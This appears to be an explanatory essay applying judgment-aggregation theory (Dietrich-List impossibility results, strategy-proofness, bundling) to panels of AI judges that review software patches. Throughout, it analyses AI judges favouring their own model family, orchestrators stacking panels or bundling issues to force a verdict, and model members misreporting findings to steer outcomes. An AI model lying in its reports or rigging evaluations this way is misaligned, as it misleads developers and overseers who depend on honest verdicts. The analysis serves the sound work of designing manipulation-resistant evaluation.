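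*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared the median score of three or four judges with the score of the most accurate single judge in the group. The median was not clearly better on any of seven sets of items. Panels are still useful when nobody knows which judge is best, but a four-to-one vote can be much weaker evidence than it looks. The enlarged committee accepted *q* by four votes to one, but those four votes came from only two distinct models, A and C.

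### Judges that favour their own family

An orchestrator can also help a particular model's output win by appointing judges that are likely to favour it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which.

To separate favouritism from quality, the study compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. A model may rank its own answer highly because the answer is good. Claude Opus 5, for example, ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also judged its answers the best. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the others did. All eight models favoured their own answers, by amounts ranging from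 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Judges from the same family as the model that wrote an answer ranked it an average of 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. This average includes the models' rankings of their own answers, so it doesn't show how much they favour other models in their family. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced self-preference slightly, by 0.09 positions, which suggests that judges respond to something in the text, such as its style. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the results show that the judges disagree in a predictable direction but not which judges are right.

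In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured how such preferences change verdicts. A judge from each of four open-weight model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared every pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. Although no judge saw its own output, each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge of the same family than from the other three.

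They then used a balanced panel, with one judge per family, as a reference. When one judge on a panel shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from the reference. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of the outcomes. Favouritism may not explain all of these changes. A panel with only Gemma as judge disagreed with the reference 58.3% of the time, mostly because Gemma tended to pick whichever answer came first. But Awuni and colleagues didn't search for the panel that would help a given candidate most, which a determined orchestrator could do.

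Other studies found smaller or less uniform effects. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which measures personality traits in model outputs, replaced a Gemini annotator with a Claude one. Relative to GPT models, the Gemini models' scores fell by 0.025 and the Claude models' rose by 0.016. Differences this small matter only when the candidates are close, as they often are at the top of a ranking.

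Selecting judges by merit doesn't make the selection neutral. The system in *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) predicts how reliable each available judge will be on each text, appoints the judges it rates highest, and gives the most reliable ones the most weight. This may well produce better panels, but whoever trains the predictor influences who sits on each panel.

A reasonable criterion for choosing judges can exclude a point of view. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), which examines Thai bar-exam essays, one human examiner gave a contested answer 1 point and the other two gave it 7 and 8. An orchestrator that chooses the models closest to the human average would exclude any model that agreed with the first examiner. If the rules are unclear on the issue, the resulting panel would hide the disagreement.

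### Giving each member part of the agenda

The orchestrator can also keep all the members and decide which issues each one votes on. Baumeister, Erdélyi and colleagues, in *Complexity of Manipulative Attacks in Judgment Aggregation for Premise-Based Quota Rules*, call this control by bundling judges. The premises are already divided into parts, and the chair assigns each judge to one part. Each group votes only on its own premises, and the conclusions follow from the combined results. The idea comes from European Union committees whose subcommittees each vote on different issues in the same piece of legislation.

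Suppose one group judges whether the patch has functional faults and another judges whether it has security faults.

| Judges of *p* | Judges of *q* | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | C | accepted |
| B | A, C | accepted |
| C | A, B | rejected |
| A, C | B | rejected |

In the first two rows, B judges function and C judges security, so neither is asked about the fault it has found. Every vote is yes, and the records show a unanimous committee. In the last two rows, each critic judges the area where it sees a fault, and the patch fails however the orchestrator breaks ties. (If B and C judge the same premise, they split, and the tie-breaking rule decides.)

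Dividing the work this way can be sensible, since some models may be better than others at finding security faults. But if each model answers only its assigned question, nobody can tell afterwards whether a different assignment would have changed the verdict.

### Putting several issues to one vote

Grouping can change results even when the issues are logically unrelated. Suppose a developer submits three unrelated changes to a program, and a committee decides whether to accept them. In the last column, each member accepts the whole package if it approves of most of the changes.

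| | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Member 3 | no | no | no | no |
| Majority | yes | no | no | yes |

If the committee votes on each change separately, only the first passes. If it votes on all three as a single package, they all pass, although two of the three members oppose change 2 and two oppose change 3.

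Alon, Falik and colleagues (2013), in *Bundling Attacks in Judgment Aggregation*, study a chair who divides independent issues into bundles like this. A member approves a bundle if they support at least half of its issues, so a tie counts as approval. Ties can't occur in a bundle of three issues, but they can in a bundle of two. Suppose the developer submits only changes 2 and 3 together, and members 1 and 2 each like one of them. Under this rule, both members approve and the bundle passes. If members had to like more than half of the changes, all three would reject it.

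Bundling can even reverse every decision. In one cited example, two of five members support each of three issues, so each issue fails on its own. But three members support two issues each, so the bundle passes three to two. A bundle can pass only if at least half the members each support at least half of it, so the chair cannot get everything approved if fewer than a quarter of all the individual answers are yes.

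Alon and colleagues also study the case where each member agrees with the chair on each issue with the same probability, independently of everything else. If that probability is above one half and there are many issues, a single bundle of all the issues almost always passes. At exactly one half, there is almost always a division into bundles that gets the chair every answer it wants. The chair puts some slightly unpopular issues into groups of three and keeps the groups that happen to pass. Average support for the remaining issues then rises just above one half, so they can pass as one large bundle. Below one half, the chair almost always fails to get even one issue through, unless the committee is very small compared with the number of issues.

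They compare this to gerrymandering, in which politicians draw electoral districts to their advantage. Here, issues take the place of voters and bundles take the place of districts. The probabilities are only a rough guide for AI committees, which are usually small and whose members' opinions are far from independent.

The outcome also depends on how the members judge a bundle. If they accept it only when they like everything in it, as a reviewer looking for any fault would, all three reject the developer's package, and the popular first change fails with it. An orchestrator that writes the members' instructions can therefore make bundling favour acceptance or rejection. The MARS reviewers' instruction to look for unrelated additions gives them a reason to object to such packages.

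Jones, Chervenak and Christakis, in *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas*, find that bundling generally has good results for the group and saves time and effort, but prevents people from expressing a view on each issue. Saving effort is a weaker reason to bundle for a panel of models, since three models need only nine calls to vote on the three changes separately, compared with three calls to vote on them together.

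## When one member can gain by misreporting

We saw that model B can stop the committee from accepting *c* (free of faults) under the premise-based rule. It does this by denying *p* (no functional fault) as well as *q* (no security fault), although it has found only a security fault.

| | *p* | *q* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's honest view | yes | no | no |
| Committee, if B reports honestly | yes | yes | yes |
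| Committee, if B also denies *p* | no | yes | no |

B gets the verdict it considers right, but the committee now reports a functional fault that B does not believe in and overlooks the security fault that B found. The developer will therefore look for the wrong problem. The committee agrees with B on one question out of three whether or not B lies, so B benefits from lying only if it cares more about the verdict than about the reasons for it.

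### Opportunity and incentive

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, separate the opportunity to manipulate from the incentive. A member can manipulate a rule on a proposition if its honest answer differs from the committee's and it could change the committee's answer to match its own by submitting a different judgment set. A rule is non-manipulable if no member has such an opportunity on any proposition for any profile. This definition does not depend on preferences, so B can have an opportunity on *c* whether or not it cares about *c*.

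A rule is strategy-proof if no member ever prefers the result of misreporting to the result of reporting honestly. Whether a rule meets this condition depends on what members want. Suppose each member likes one result at least as much as another whenever it matches their own judgments on every question where the other does. This assumption leaves open which questions matter most to them. Dietrich and List prove that a rule is strategy-proof for all such preferences exactly when it is non-manipulable.

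The two ideas differ when a member wants the committee to reach a verdict the member doesn't believe. In an example from Baumeister and colleagues, four judges will hire a candidate if at least three of them credit her with expertise in the same area of law. Two judges credit her with expertise in drug cases. The other two, including a judge called Don, see no relevant expertise, so honest voting would turn her down. But Don finds her attractive and votes that she has expertise in drug cases, which gives her the third vote she needs. Don had an incentive to lie, but his lie doesn't count as manipulation under the first definition, because the honest result already matched his honest judgment.

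For the same reason, a dictatorship is always non-manipulable but not always strategy-proof, because a dictator may want the committee to announce something they think is false. A model whose instructions reward it for getting patches approved could be in Don's position.

### Which rules are non-manipulable?

Dietrich and List show that, if members may submit any complete and consistent judgment set, a rule is non-manipulable exactly when it is independent and monotonic. A rule is independent if the committee's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question. It is monotonic if extra support for the committee's answer never overturns that answer.

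To see that these properties are sufficient, suppose a committee accepts *c* although B rejects it. Whatever else B reports, it must either reject or accept *c*. If B reports rejecting *c*, nobody's answer on *c* has changed, so by independence the committee still accepts *c*. If B reports accepting *c*, *c* has gained a supporter, so by monotonicity the committee still accepts it. The same reasoning applies if the committee rejects something that B accepts.

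Conversely, a non-manipulable rule must be monotonic. If it weren't, there would be a case in which the committee accepts *c* and B rejects it, but the committee would stop accepting *c* if B switched to accepting it. If B honestly opposed *c*, B could then defeat it by pretending to support it.

The rule must also be independent. Suppose each member's answer on *c* is the same in two profiles, though other answers may differ, and we turn the first profile into the second by changing one member's judgment set at a time. Each switch leaves that member's answer on *c* unchanged, so if the committee's answer on *c* changes, the committee disagrees with the member either before or after the switch. A member who honestly holds the judgment set from the case where they disagree could submit the other set and make the committee agree with it on *c*. A non-manipulable rule therefore gives the same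 answer on *c* in both profiles.

The premise-based rule is not independent, as we saw when C found a second fault and the verdict changed although nobody's answer on *c* had. If C only pretends to find that fault, the rule receives the same answers and gives the same verdict. So if an orchestrator uses a rule that lets new evidence about a premise change the verdict, a false report about that premise can change it too.

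The Kemeny rule isn't independent either. It produces a three-way tie on the original answers, and we can suppose the tie-breaker favours A's set, which accepts the patch. If B denies *p* as well as *q*, C's set becomes the only winner, with three disagreements in total, and the committee rejects the patch.

Independence alone does not prevent a member from gaining by misreporting. Suppose a committee accepts exactly the propositions that an odd number of members accept. A and B accept *p* and C rejects it, so *p* has two supporters and fails. If A votes against *p*, only one supporter remains and *p* passes, which is what A wanted.

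Majority voting on every proposition passes both tests, although its answers can contradict each other. But it protects only against members who act alone. In the earlier bundling example, three of the five members each supported two of the three issues and the other two members supported none, so every issue failed when voted on separately. If those three members agree to support all the issues, everything passes without bundling, and each of them gets its way on two issues instead of one.

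Baumeister and colleagues report that, for rules that meet two further conditions of even-handedness, independence and monotonicity are necessary and sufficient to resist groups of up to two manipulators who want to reduce their total number of disagreements with the result. This no longer holds for groups of three or more. When two members disagree about a question, changing its answer helps one as much as it hurts the other. In a group of three, a change can help two members and hurt only the third, who can be compensated on other questions.

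### The impossibility theorem

The next question is whether a non-manipulable rule can also answer every question consistently. Dietrich and List consider rules with four properties:

- Universal domain: members may submit any combination of complete and consistent judgment sets.
- Collective rationality: the committee's judgment set is always complete and consistent.
- Responsiveness: for every proposition that could be true or false, the committee accepts it under at least one profile and does not accept it under at least one other.
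- Non-manipulability: no member ever has an opportunity to manipulate.

They prove that only dictatorships have all four properties if the agenda is path-connected, meaning that chains of conditional entailment link every proposition to every other.

The proof begins by replacing non-manipulability with independence and monotonicity. By responsiveness, the committee accepts *p* under some profile. If the members who reject *p* there switch to accepting it one by one, monotonicity keeps *p* accepted. By independence, the members' judgments on other propositions don't affect this result, so the committee accepts *p* whenever all members do. The chains of entailment then ensure that the same groups of members win on every proposition, by the reasoning already described for agenda setters.

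A path-connected agenda also contains contradictions in which at least three propositions are essential. If every pair of members could win but no member could win alone, three members could each reject a different one of these propositions and the committee would still accept them all, contradicting itself. So some member must be able to win alone, and that member is a dictator for the same reasons as before.

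This theorem covers more agendas than the Arrow-like theorem about independence, which also requires the agenda to be pair-negatable. On the agenda with *p*, *q* and "the patch has either both kinds of fault or neither", the odd-number rule is an exception to the Arrow-like theorem but not to this one, because the rule is manipulable.

For some agendas with very rich connections, a weaker assumption than responsiveness is enough, namely that the rule doesn't return the same judgment set whatever the members say. One example is an agenda of four complete descriptions of the patch (no fault, a security fault only, a functional fault only, both).

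List and Puppe (2007) explain in *Judgment aggregation* that the agenda condition is exact. If an agenda is not path-connected, there is a non-dictatorial rule that is independent and monotonic, respects unanimity and always gives complete and consistent answers. But such a rule may be unattractive. For instance, it could let one member decide some questions alone and another decide the rest.

Dietrich and List compare their theorem with one that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings of the options. If voters may submit any ranking and at least three options can win, only a dictatorship is strategy-proof. In Dietrich and List's theorem, path-connectedness and responsiveness serve the same purpose as the requirement of three possible winners, because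 they exclude problems that are too simple for the difficulty to arise. With two options, as with one yes/no question, majority voting is strategy-proof.

The two theorems differ even when a judge panel ranks outputs. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem concerns only which output comes first. Dietrich and List's theorem applies to rules that produce a whole ranking, and it treats a lie as manipulation if it makes the panel order any two outputs as the liar would, even the two worst. A panel that publishes a ranking therefore has to guard against more kinds of manipulation than one that only names a winner.

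### Does the theorem apply to the patch?

Published results on this can seem to conflict. Dietrich and List say that "conjunctive agendas", in which a conclusion holds exactly when all the premises do, are path-connected, and Baumeister and colleagues repeat this. But Nehring and Puppe (2007) prove in *Consistent Judgement Aggregation* that the agenda with *p*, *q* and "*p* and *q*" allows rules without a dictator.

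The explanation is that "conjunctive agenda" has two meanings. Dietrich and List's version includes the rule linking the premises to the conclusion, so members can reject that rule. Baumeister and colleagues' version has only the premises and the conclusion, and they note the difference in a footnote. As in the contract case, the agenda *p*, *q* and *c* becomes path-connected only if the committee also votes on the rule ("a patch is free of faults exactly when it has neither kind").

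A chain then leads all the way from "there is a functional fault" to "there is no functional fault":

1. If there is a functional fault, and the patch is nevertheless free of faults, then the criterion is false.
2. If the criterion is false, and there is a functional fault, then the patch is free of faults.
3. If the patch is free of faults, and the criterion is true, then there is no functional fault.

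The chain shows only how closely the answers are connected. It doesn't prove that a faulty patch has no fault, because each step adds a different assumption.

The second step looks odd because it reads "exactly when" as saying only that two statements are both true or both false. If a patch has a functional fault and isn't free of faults, this reading automatically makes the criterion true of it. But a reviewer could sensibly agree that the patch is faulty and still reject the criterion because it ignores slowness. Dietrich and List note that their impossibility results don't apply to conjunctive agendas if one reads the connection as this reviewer does, as a stronger, hypothetical claim. Most people would probably read a question about an acceptance policy that way, so an orchestrator shouldn't assume that adding one always makes the theorem apply.

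Leaving the criterion off the agenda helps less than one might hope. Nehring and Puppe show that if an independent and monotonic rule on *p*, *q* and *c* gives complete, consistent answers and can produce every possible judgment set, then it has a fixed group of members and accepts a proposition exactly when everyone in that group accepts it. Three members can form seven such groups, so there are seven such rules. The table applies them to the honest answers of A, B and C.

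| Members who must all say yes | *p* | *q* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | yes | yes | yes |
| B alone, or A and B | yes | no | no |
| C alone, or A and C | no | yes | no |
| B and C, or all three | no | no | no |

Three of the seven rules are dictatorships. In the other four, at least two members have a veto on every question, and only the unanimity rule treats all members alike. B can manipulate majority voting on the premises, so it is not one of the seven.

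### Scores and estimates

Judge panels often give scores instead of yes/no answers. Suppose three judges score an answer 7, 7 and 4. The average is 6, which the third judge considers too high. If this judge reports 1 instead of 4, the average falls to 5, but the median stays at 7.

Dietrich and List (2026) adapt the definition of manipulation to such cases. A member can manipulate a score if the result differs from its honest score and it can bring the result closer to that score by misreporting, even if it cannot make them equal. The third judge would need to report −2 to bring the average down to 4, but any report below 4 brings the average closer.

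A member who thinks the median is too high has a score below it. Reporting an even lower score leaves the median unchanged, and reporting a higher one can only leave it unchanged or raise it. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a member who thinks the median is too low, and a member whose score is the median already has the result it wants. Using the panel's lowest score as the verdict also gives members no reason to misreport. The third judge could lower the result from 4 to 1, but that would move it away from the judge's own view. The drawback of using the lowest score is that one harsh or mistaken judge decides the result.

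Their Theorem 2 shows that if members may submit any consistent evaluations, a non-manipulable rule must satisfy two conditions. The first is independence, applied to each score separately. The second is "reinforcement monotonicity", which means that the result doesn't change when another member adopts it as its own evaluation. The average violates the second condition. If the third judge changes its score from 4 to 6, which was the original average, the average rises to about 6.7.

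These two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. To guarantee non-manipulability, the result must also stay the same when a member's score moves closer to it without reaching it. And if a member whose score matched the result changes that score, the result must not move further in that direction than the score did.

An orchestrator can accidentally lose the median's protection against misreporting. When *DLawBench* removes a judge and switches from the median to the mean, each of the two remaining judges can pull the result toward its own score by exaggerating. Taking the lower of the two scores would prevent this but always favour the harsher judge.

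### Scores that depend on one another

Taking the median of linked scores has the same problem as majority voting on linked propositions. Suppose three judges score a patch for function and security, and its overall score is the lower of the two.

| | Function | Security | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Median | 9 | 9 | 3 |

The medians are inconsistent, since a patch that scores 9 for both function and security should score 9 overall. The orchestrator could derive the overall score from the medians for function and security, but then B could report 3 for function. The median for function would fall to 3, and so would the overall score, which B honestly thinks should be 3.

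Dietrich and List (2026) give an example with experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the two. The median estimates for the first two are €106,000 and 26 million, which imply a GDP of €2,756 billion. But the median estimate for GDP itself is €2,900 billion, which is also the first expert's estimate. If the panel derives GDP from the other two medians, this expert can report 27 million workers instead of an honest 25 million. That raises the median number of workers to 27 million, further from the expert's honest estimate, but it also raises the derived GDP to €2,862 billion, much closer to the expert's estimate of GDP.

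They call a problem non-simple if some combination of values for three or more variables is impossible but becomes possible when any one of the values is left out. For example, scores of 9 for function, 9 for security and 3 overall cannot all be right, but any two of them can. If the only constraint were that the overall score must not exceed either of the other two, every contradiction would involve just two scores, and the problem would be simple.

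They prove in Theorem 1 that no rule for a non-simple problem has all six of these properties: it accepts all consistent evaluations, always returns a consistent result, treats members alike, treats evaluations alike in the sense of pairwise neutrality, and satisfies both independence and reinforcement monotonicity. Pairwise neutrality means that when a committee splits into two camps, each united behind one evaluation, the camp whose evaluation wins must also win if the two camps exchange evaluations.

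Theorem 3 follows from the other two. A non-manipulable rule must have the last two properties on the list, so in a non-simple problem any rule with all of the first four is manipulable.

Yes/no questions are a special case, and the agenda *p*, *q* and *c* is non-simple even when nobody votes on the criterion. The 2007 theorem did not rule out the unanimity rule on this agenda, but the rule violates pairwise neutrality, one of the properties in the 2026 theorem. Suppose A and B find no fault and C finds both kinds. The unanimity rule adopts C's view. If the two sides swap views, C alone finds no fault, and the rule adopts the view of A and B. The rule treats the members equally but is biased toward finding faults. Whether this bias is a defect depends on how much worse it is to admit a bad patch than to reject a good one.

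Asking members for probabilities doesn't help either. *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2023) proves that under every non-dictatorial rule that preserves consensus, a member can sometimes move a collective probability closer to its true belief by misreporting, except in trivial cases.

Taking the median does not solve the problem, because the medians for the different possibilities may not add up to 100%. Suppose the patch has either no fault, only a security fault or only a functional fault. Each of three models assigns 80% to a different possibility and 10% to each of the others. The median for every possibility is 10%, so the medians add up to 30%. Averages would always add up to 100%, but members can move them by exaggerating.

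### Giving up a complete verdict

The theorems still allow several solutions, one of which is to let the committee leave some questions unanswered. The conclusion-based rule does this. It is independent and monotonic, so B cannot gain by misreporting under it, but the committee gives no reasons for its verdict.

A committee could instead vote on every question but require a majority large enough to rule out contradictions. Such a rule is independent and monotonic but, as we saw, it would leave A, B and C without an answer to any of the three questions.

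In larger committees, the orchestrator may infer answers that the committee left open. The earlier committee of five, which needed four votes to accept anything, accepted *p* and *q* but left *c* open. If the orchestrator then concludes that the patch is free of faults, the member who found only a functional fault could have prevented this by also denying *q*, which would have left *q* with only three votes. The rule resists manipulation only as long as nobody acts on what the accepted answers imply.

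### Restricting the answers or the questions

Majority voting and the median work well when the members' disagreements have a simple pattern. For scores, Dietrich and List (2026) suggest comonotonic profiles. In such a profile, one can order the judges from strict to lenient so that a more lenient judge never scores any question lower than a stricter one does. With an odd number of judges, the middle judge's score is then the median on every question. The medians are consistent because they are that judge's own scores.

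For yes/no questions, the corresponding condition is the one List used for path dependence: the members can be placed in a single order so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. Dietrich and List mention the hypothesis that discussion can bring a group closer to this pattern, because members may come to agree on what their disagreement is about.

An orchestrator can't make members disagree only in ways that meet the condition. A panel that pairs a model good at finding security faults with one good at finding functional faults will often fail it, though the orchestrator may have good reason to choose that mix.

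A false report can also break the pattern. Suppose A finds no fault, B finds a security fault and a third member finds both kinds. The members line up in that order, and the majority adopts B's view. If the third member reports only a functional fault, the answers become those of the original A, B and C, and the majority contradicts itself. The third member hasn't improved the majority's answer to any question, but the result now depends on how the orchestrator resolves contradictions.

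A very large committee could help in theory. If members judge independently, and each is more likely than not to avoid overestimating each value and more likely than not to avoid underestimating it, the median for each value is almost always correct. The medians are then almost always consistent with one another, because the true values are. Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic, and they are even less realistic for AI committees because language models share errors.

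It is easier to restrict the questions. List and Puppe explain that majority voting with an odd number of members always gives consistent answers if and only if every minimal inconsistent set on the agenda contains exactly two propositions. Majority voting is independent and monotonic, so on these agendas it is also non-manipulable. The threshold questions about a fault's severity have this property, and so do unconnected questions. But the orchestrator then can't ask about *p*, *q* and *c* together, so it has to give up either the verdict or some of the reasons.

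### Protecting only some of the answers

The remaining option is to require non-manipulability on only part of the agenda. Dietrich and List's theorem also holds for parts of an agenda, so a rule is non-manipulable on *p* and *q* exactly when it is independent and monotonic on *p* and *q*. The premise-based rule meets this condition because it takes an ordinary majority vote on each premise. B's lie doesn't contradict this, because it moved the committee's answer on *p* away from B's own view.

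The median works in the same way when an orchestrator uses it for some scores and derives the others from them. No judge can bring the function or security score closer to its own by misreporting, but a judge can still manipulate the overall score derived from them. As with yes/no questions, the result also depends on which variables the orchestrator treats as basic. Dietrich and List (2026) warn that there may be no clear way to choose these variables for a complex system such as the economy or the climate.

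This protection is enough if the members care only about the premises, since they then have no reason to misreport *p* to change *c*. It is least useful where only the verdict has consequences. For example, if an automatic gate blocks or admits patches according to *c* and nobody reads the answers on *p* and *q*, the rule protects only those unread answers, and members can still manipulate *c*.

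## What a strategic member wants and knows

Model B can block the patch by denying *p* (no functional fault), but it will do so only if it wants to and knows enough to see that the lie would work. We can't infer from its own judgments what it wants the committee to conclude, as we saw with Don, the judge who said a job candidate had expertise he didn't think she had.

As Dietrich and List point out, what members believe and what they want the committee to conclude coincide if they only want it to get things right, since each considers its own judgments true. The two can also coincide for members with practical aims. If all members want the same result but disagree about the facts, each may want its own view adopted because it expects the others' views to lead to bad decisions.

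### Caring about the verdict or the reasons

An outcome-oriented member cares only whether the committee's conclusion matches its own, while a reason-oriented member cares only whether the committee's answers on the premises match its own. B might be outcome-oriented if an automatic gate admits or blocks patches and nobody reads the reasons. B might be reason-oriented if the developer fixes whatever faults the committee reports, or if the answers on the premises set precedents for later patches.

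If A and C report honestly under the premise-based rule, B's lie changes the committee's answers on *p* and *c* (free of faults) from yes to no and leaves its answer on *q* (no security fault) at yes. An outcome-oriented B prefers to lie because it believes the correct answer on *c* is no. A reason-oriented B prefers the honest result, which matches its view on *p*, because the result of lying matches its view on neither premise.

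A reason-oriented member cannot gain by lying under this rule, because a false answer on a premise can only push the committee away from the member's own view of that premise. The conclusion-based rule is strategy-proof for both kinds of member.

Dietrich and List note that advocates of deliberative democracy often expect people to be reason-oriented in deliberation, while economists often assume that people care about outcomes. They regard the question of which view is right as empirical. For a language model, the answer may depend on its instructions and training. Rewarding a model whenever the committee reaches the right verdict would give it a reason to care about *c* alone, whereas a model rewarded only for the accuracy of its own answers would have no reason to care what the committee decides.

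### Caring about both

Many members will presumably care about the verdict and the reasons. Theorists use three assumptions about such members, each stronger than the one before:

- Top-respecting preferences: the member likes no result better than its own judgment set.
- Closeness-respecting preferences: the member likes one result at least as much as another if it matches the member's judgments wherever the other does.
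- Hamming-distance preferences: the member counts the questions on which a result differs from its own judgments, and prefers results with fewer differences.

A weaker assumption about what members want makes it harder for a rule to be strategy-proof, because the rule has to deter more kinds of member. A top-respecting member might prefer a result that contradicts its views on every question to one that contradicts them on only one.

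The table shows whether B gains by denying *p* when A and C are honest.

| B's preferences | Honest result (yes, yes, yes) | Result of the lie (no, yes, no) | Does B gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-oriented | wrong on *c* | right on *c* | yes |
| Reason-oriented | right on *p* only | wrong on both premises | no |
| Hamming-distance | two differences | two differences | no |
| Closeness-respecting | right on *p* only | right on *c* only | depends on whether *p* or *c* matters more to B |
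| Top-respecting | not B's own set | not B's own set | unknown |

Baumeister and colleagues stress the difference between knowing that a member is indifferent and not knowing what it prefers. With Hamming-distance preferences, B is indifferent between the two results, and theorists usually assume that a member tells the truth when it has nothing to gain by lying. With closeness-respecting preferences, B may have a strong preference that nobody else can infer from its judgments.

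In *Strategyproof judgment aggregation under partial information*, Terzopoulou and Endriss (2019) prove that the premise-based rule is strategy-proof for members with Hamming-distance preferences when the agenda consists of premises and a conclusion that is true exactly when all the premises are true. To change the conclusion by lying, a member must reverse the committee's answer on at least one premise, which moves that answer away from the member's own view. The member therefore loses at least one agreement with the committee and gains at most one.

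This protection depends on which questions the orchestrator asks. If it adds "may we merge the patch?", whose answer is always the same as the answer to *c*, B still loses one agreement by lying but now gains two. The protection also fails if B gives *c* twice the weight of *p*.

### When everyone cares only about the verdict

Suppose all three models are outcome-oriented. A wants the committee to accept the patch and has no reason to lie. B and C each choose between reporting honestly and denying both premises. In the table, the numbers in brackets count the questions on which the committee's result differs from the honest views of B and C.

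| | C is honest | C denies both premises |
|---|---|---|
| B is honest | accepted (B 2, C 2) | rejected for a security fault (B 0, C 2) |
| B denies both premises | rejected for a functional fault (B 2, C 0) | rejected for both kinds of fault (B 1, C 1) |

If B cares only about *c*, denying both premises is never worse for it than any other report, whatever A and C do, and is sometimes better. Game theorists call this a weakly dominant strategy. C has the same strategy. If both follow it, A is the only member who supports either premise, so both premises fail and the committee rejects the patch, as it would in a direct vote on *c*.

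Dietrich and List prove that the premise-based and conclusion-based rules always give the same verdict in this case. Members who reject the conclusion deny every premise, and members who accept it already accept every premise, so each premise has the same supporters as the conclusion. Dietrich and List call this surprising because the literature treats the two rules as opposites.

The committee's reasons become less faithful to its members' findings, since it now reports two kinds of fault although no member found more than one. Its accuracy also changes. With three models that are each right about a premise 80% of the time, the premise-based rule accepts about 80% of sound patches when everyone is honest. If the members are outcome-oriented and follow their dominant strategies, it accepts about 70%, like the conclusion-based rule. An orchestrator that chose the premise-based rule to avoid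 rejecting sound patches would lose that advantage.

The result assumes that no member cares about the reasons and that every member plays its dominant strategy. Other equilibria exist. If all three models accept both premises, no single model can change the outcome by changing its report, so the committee accepts the patch even though B and C want to reject it. If B lies and C is honest, again no model can gain by changing its report. The verdict is then the same as when both lie, but the committee reports only a functional fault.

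Each member's certainty about its own verdict also matters. The members in de Clippel and Eliaz's model, by contrast, treat their own views as imperfect evidence. A member that does so might ask why the others disagree before trying to overrule them.

### How much a member needs to know

An outcome-oriented B needs no information about the other members, because denying both premises can never lower the chance that the patch is rejected. Terzopoulou and Endriss confirm that such members can manipulate the premise-based rule however little they know, so hiding the other members' answers from them does not prevent manipulation.

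The result changes for members who put the verdict first but, other things being equal, also want the committee to agree with them on as many premises as possible. Suppose B is such a member and knows that A finds no fault and that C rejects the patch, but not why C rejects it. There are two cases in which lying matters:

- If C found only a functional fault, the lie turns an acceptance into a rejection.
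- If C found both kinds of fault, honest reports would give exactly B's own judgment set, and the lie adds a functional fault that B doesn't believe in.

Terzopoulou and Endriss assume that members are cautious enough to lie only if the lie would help in some situation they consider possible and would do no harm in any other. B therefore stays honest.

They prove more generally that, for such members, hiding the others' answers on two premises is enough. On a long agenda, those answers are a tiny share of the total information. In a committee of three with ten premises, the other two members can answer the premises in 1,048,576 different ways. A member who knows all of the others' answers except those on two premises has to consider at most 16.

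But the result depends heavily on the assumption that B is cautious. Denying *p* can never lose B the verdict it wants. It can only make the record of the reasons inaccurate. If B puts the verdict first, it should accept a false entry in the record for even a small chance of changing the verdict. So a member that weighs probabilities would lie in cases where a cautious member would stay honest.

Some other rules also resist manipulation by members who know nothing about the others' judgments. One is the plurality rule, under which the committee adopts the judgment set submitted by the most members. Terzopoulou and Endriss show that with at least seven members and closeness-respecting preferences, a member without this knowledge has no incentive to lie, because abandoning its own judgment set might make that set lose. The theorem does not cover a committee of three.

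The average-voter rule chooses the submitted judgment set that disagrees least, in total, with the members' judgments. On some agendas, members can manipulate it even if they know nothing about one another. So withholding information from members doesn't make every rule strategy-proof, though it never makes a strategy-proof rule manipulable.

### Reasoning about other strategic members

So far B has assumed that the others report honestly. Terzopoulou and Endriss (2021), in *Strategic manipulation in judgment aggregation under higher-level reasoning*, call this level-1 reasoning. A level-2 member expects the others to reason at level 1, a level-3 member expects them to reason at level 2, and so on.

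Suppose B and C know each other's judgments, and both care first about the verdict and second about the reasons. At level 1, each expects the other to be honest, so each lies by denying both premises, and the committee reports both kinds of fault. At level 2, each expects the other to lie. A member who reports honestly would then expect the committee's judgments to match its own exactly, so both report honestly, and the committee accepts a patch that both of them reject. At level 3, each expects the other to be honest, so both lie again.

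The theorems show that if a rule is strategy-proof when members reason at level 1, it is strategy-proof at every higher level. If members can manipulate it at level 1, deeper reasoning doesn't solve the problem. Some higher levels may be safe, but the level right after a safe one never is. A safe level also protects the committee only if all its members reason at that level, because a single member at an unsafe level may be able to manipulate the result.

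In the paper's main example, a political party creates a job if exactly one of its leader and deputy is in favour. The leader wants the job and the deputy doesn't. If they know each other's judgments and aims, the rule is safe at every fourth level. If the leader knows the deputy's judgment but not whether the deputy cares about the result, the deputy has an incentive to lie at every level. If neither knows anything about the other's judgment, both are honest, given the same assumption of caution.

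The paper cites experiments suggesting that people usually reason through at most three levels. A panel of different models may well contain members that reason at different levels, so an orchestrator can't assume they all reason at a safe level.

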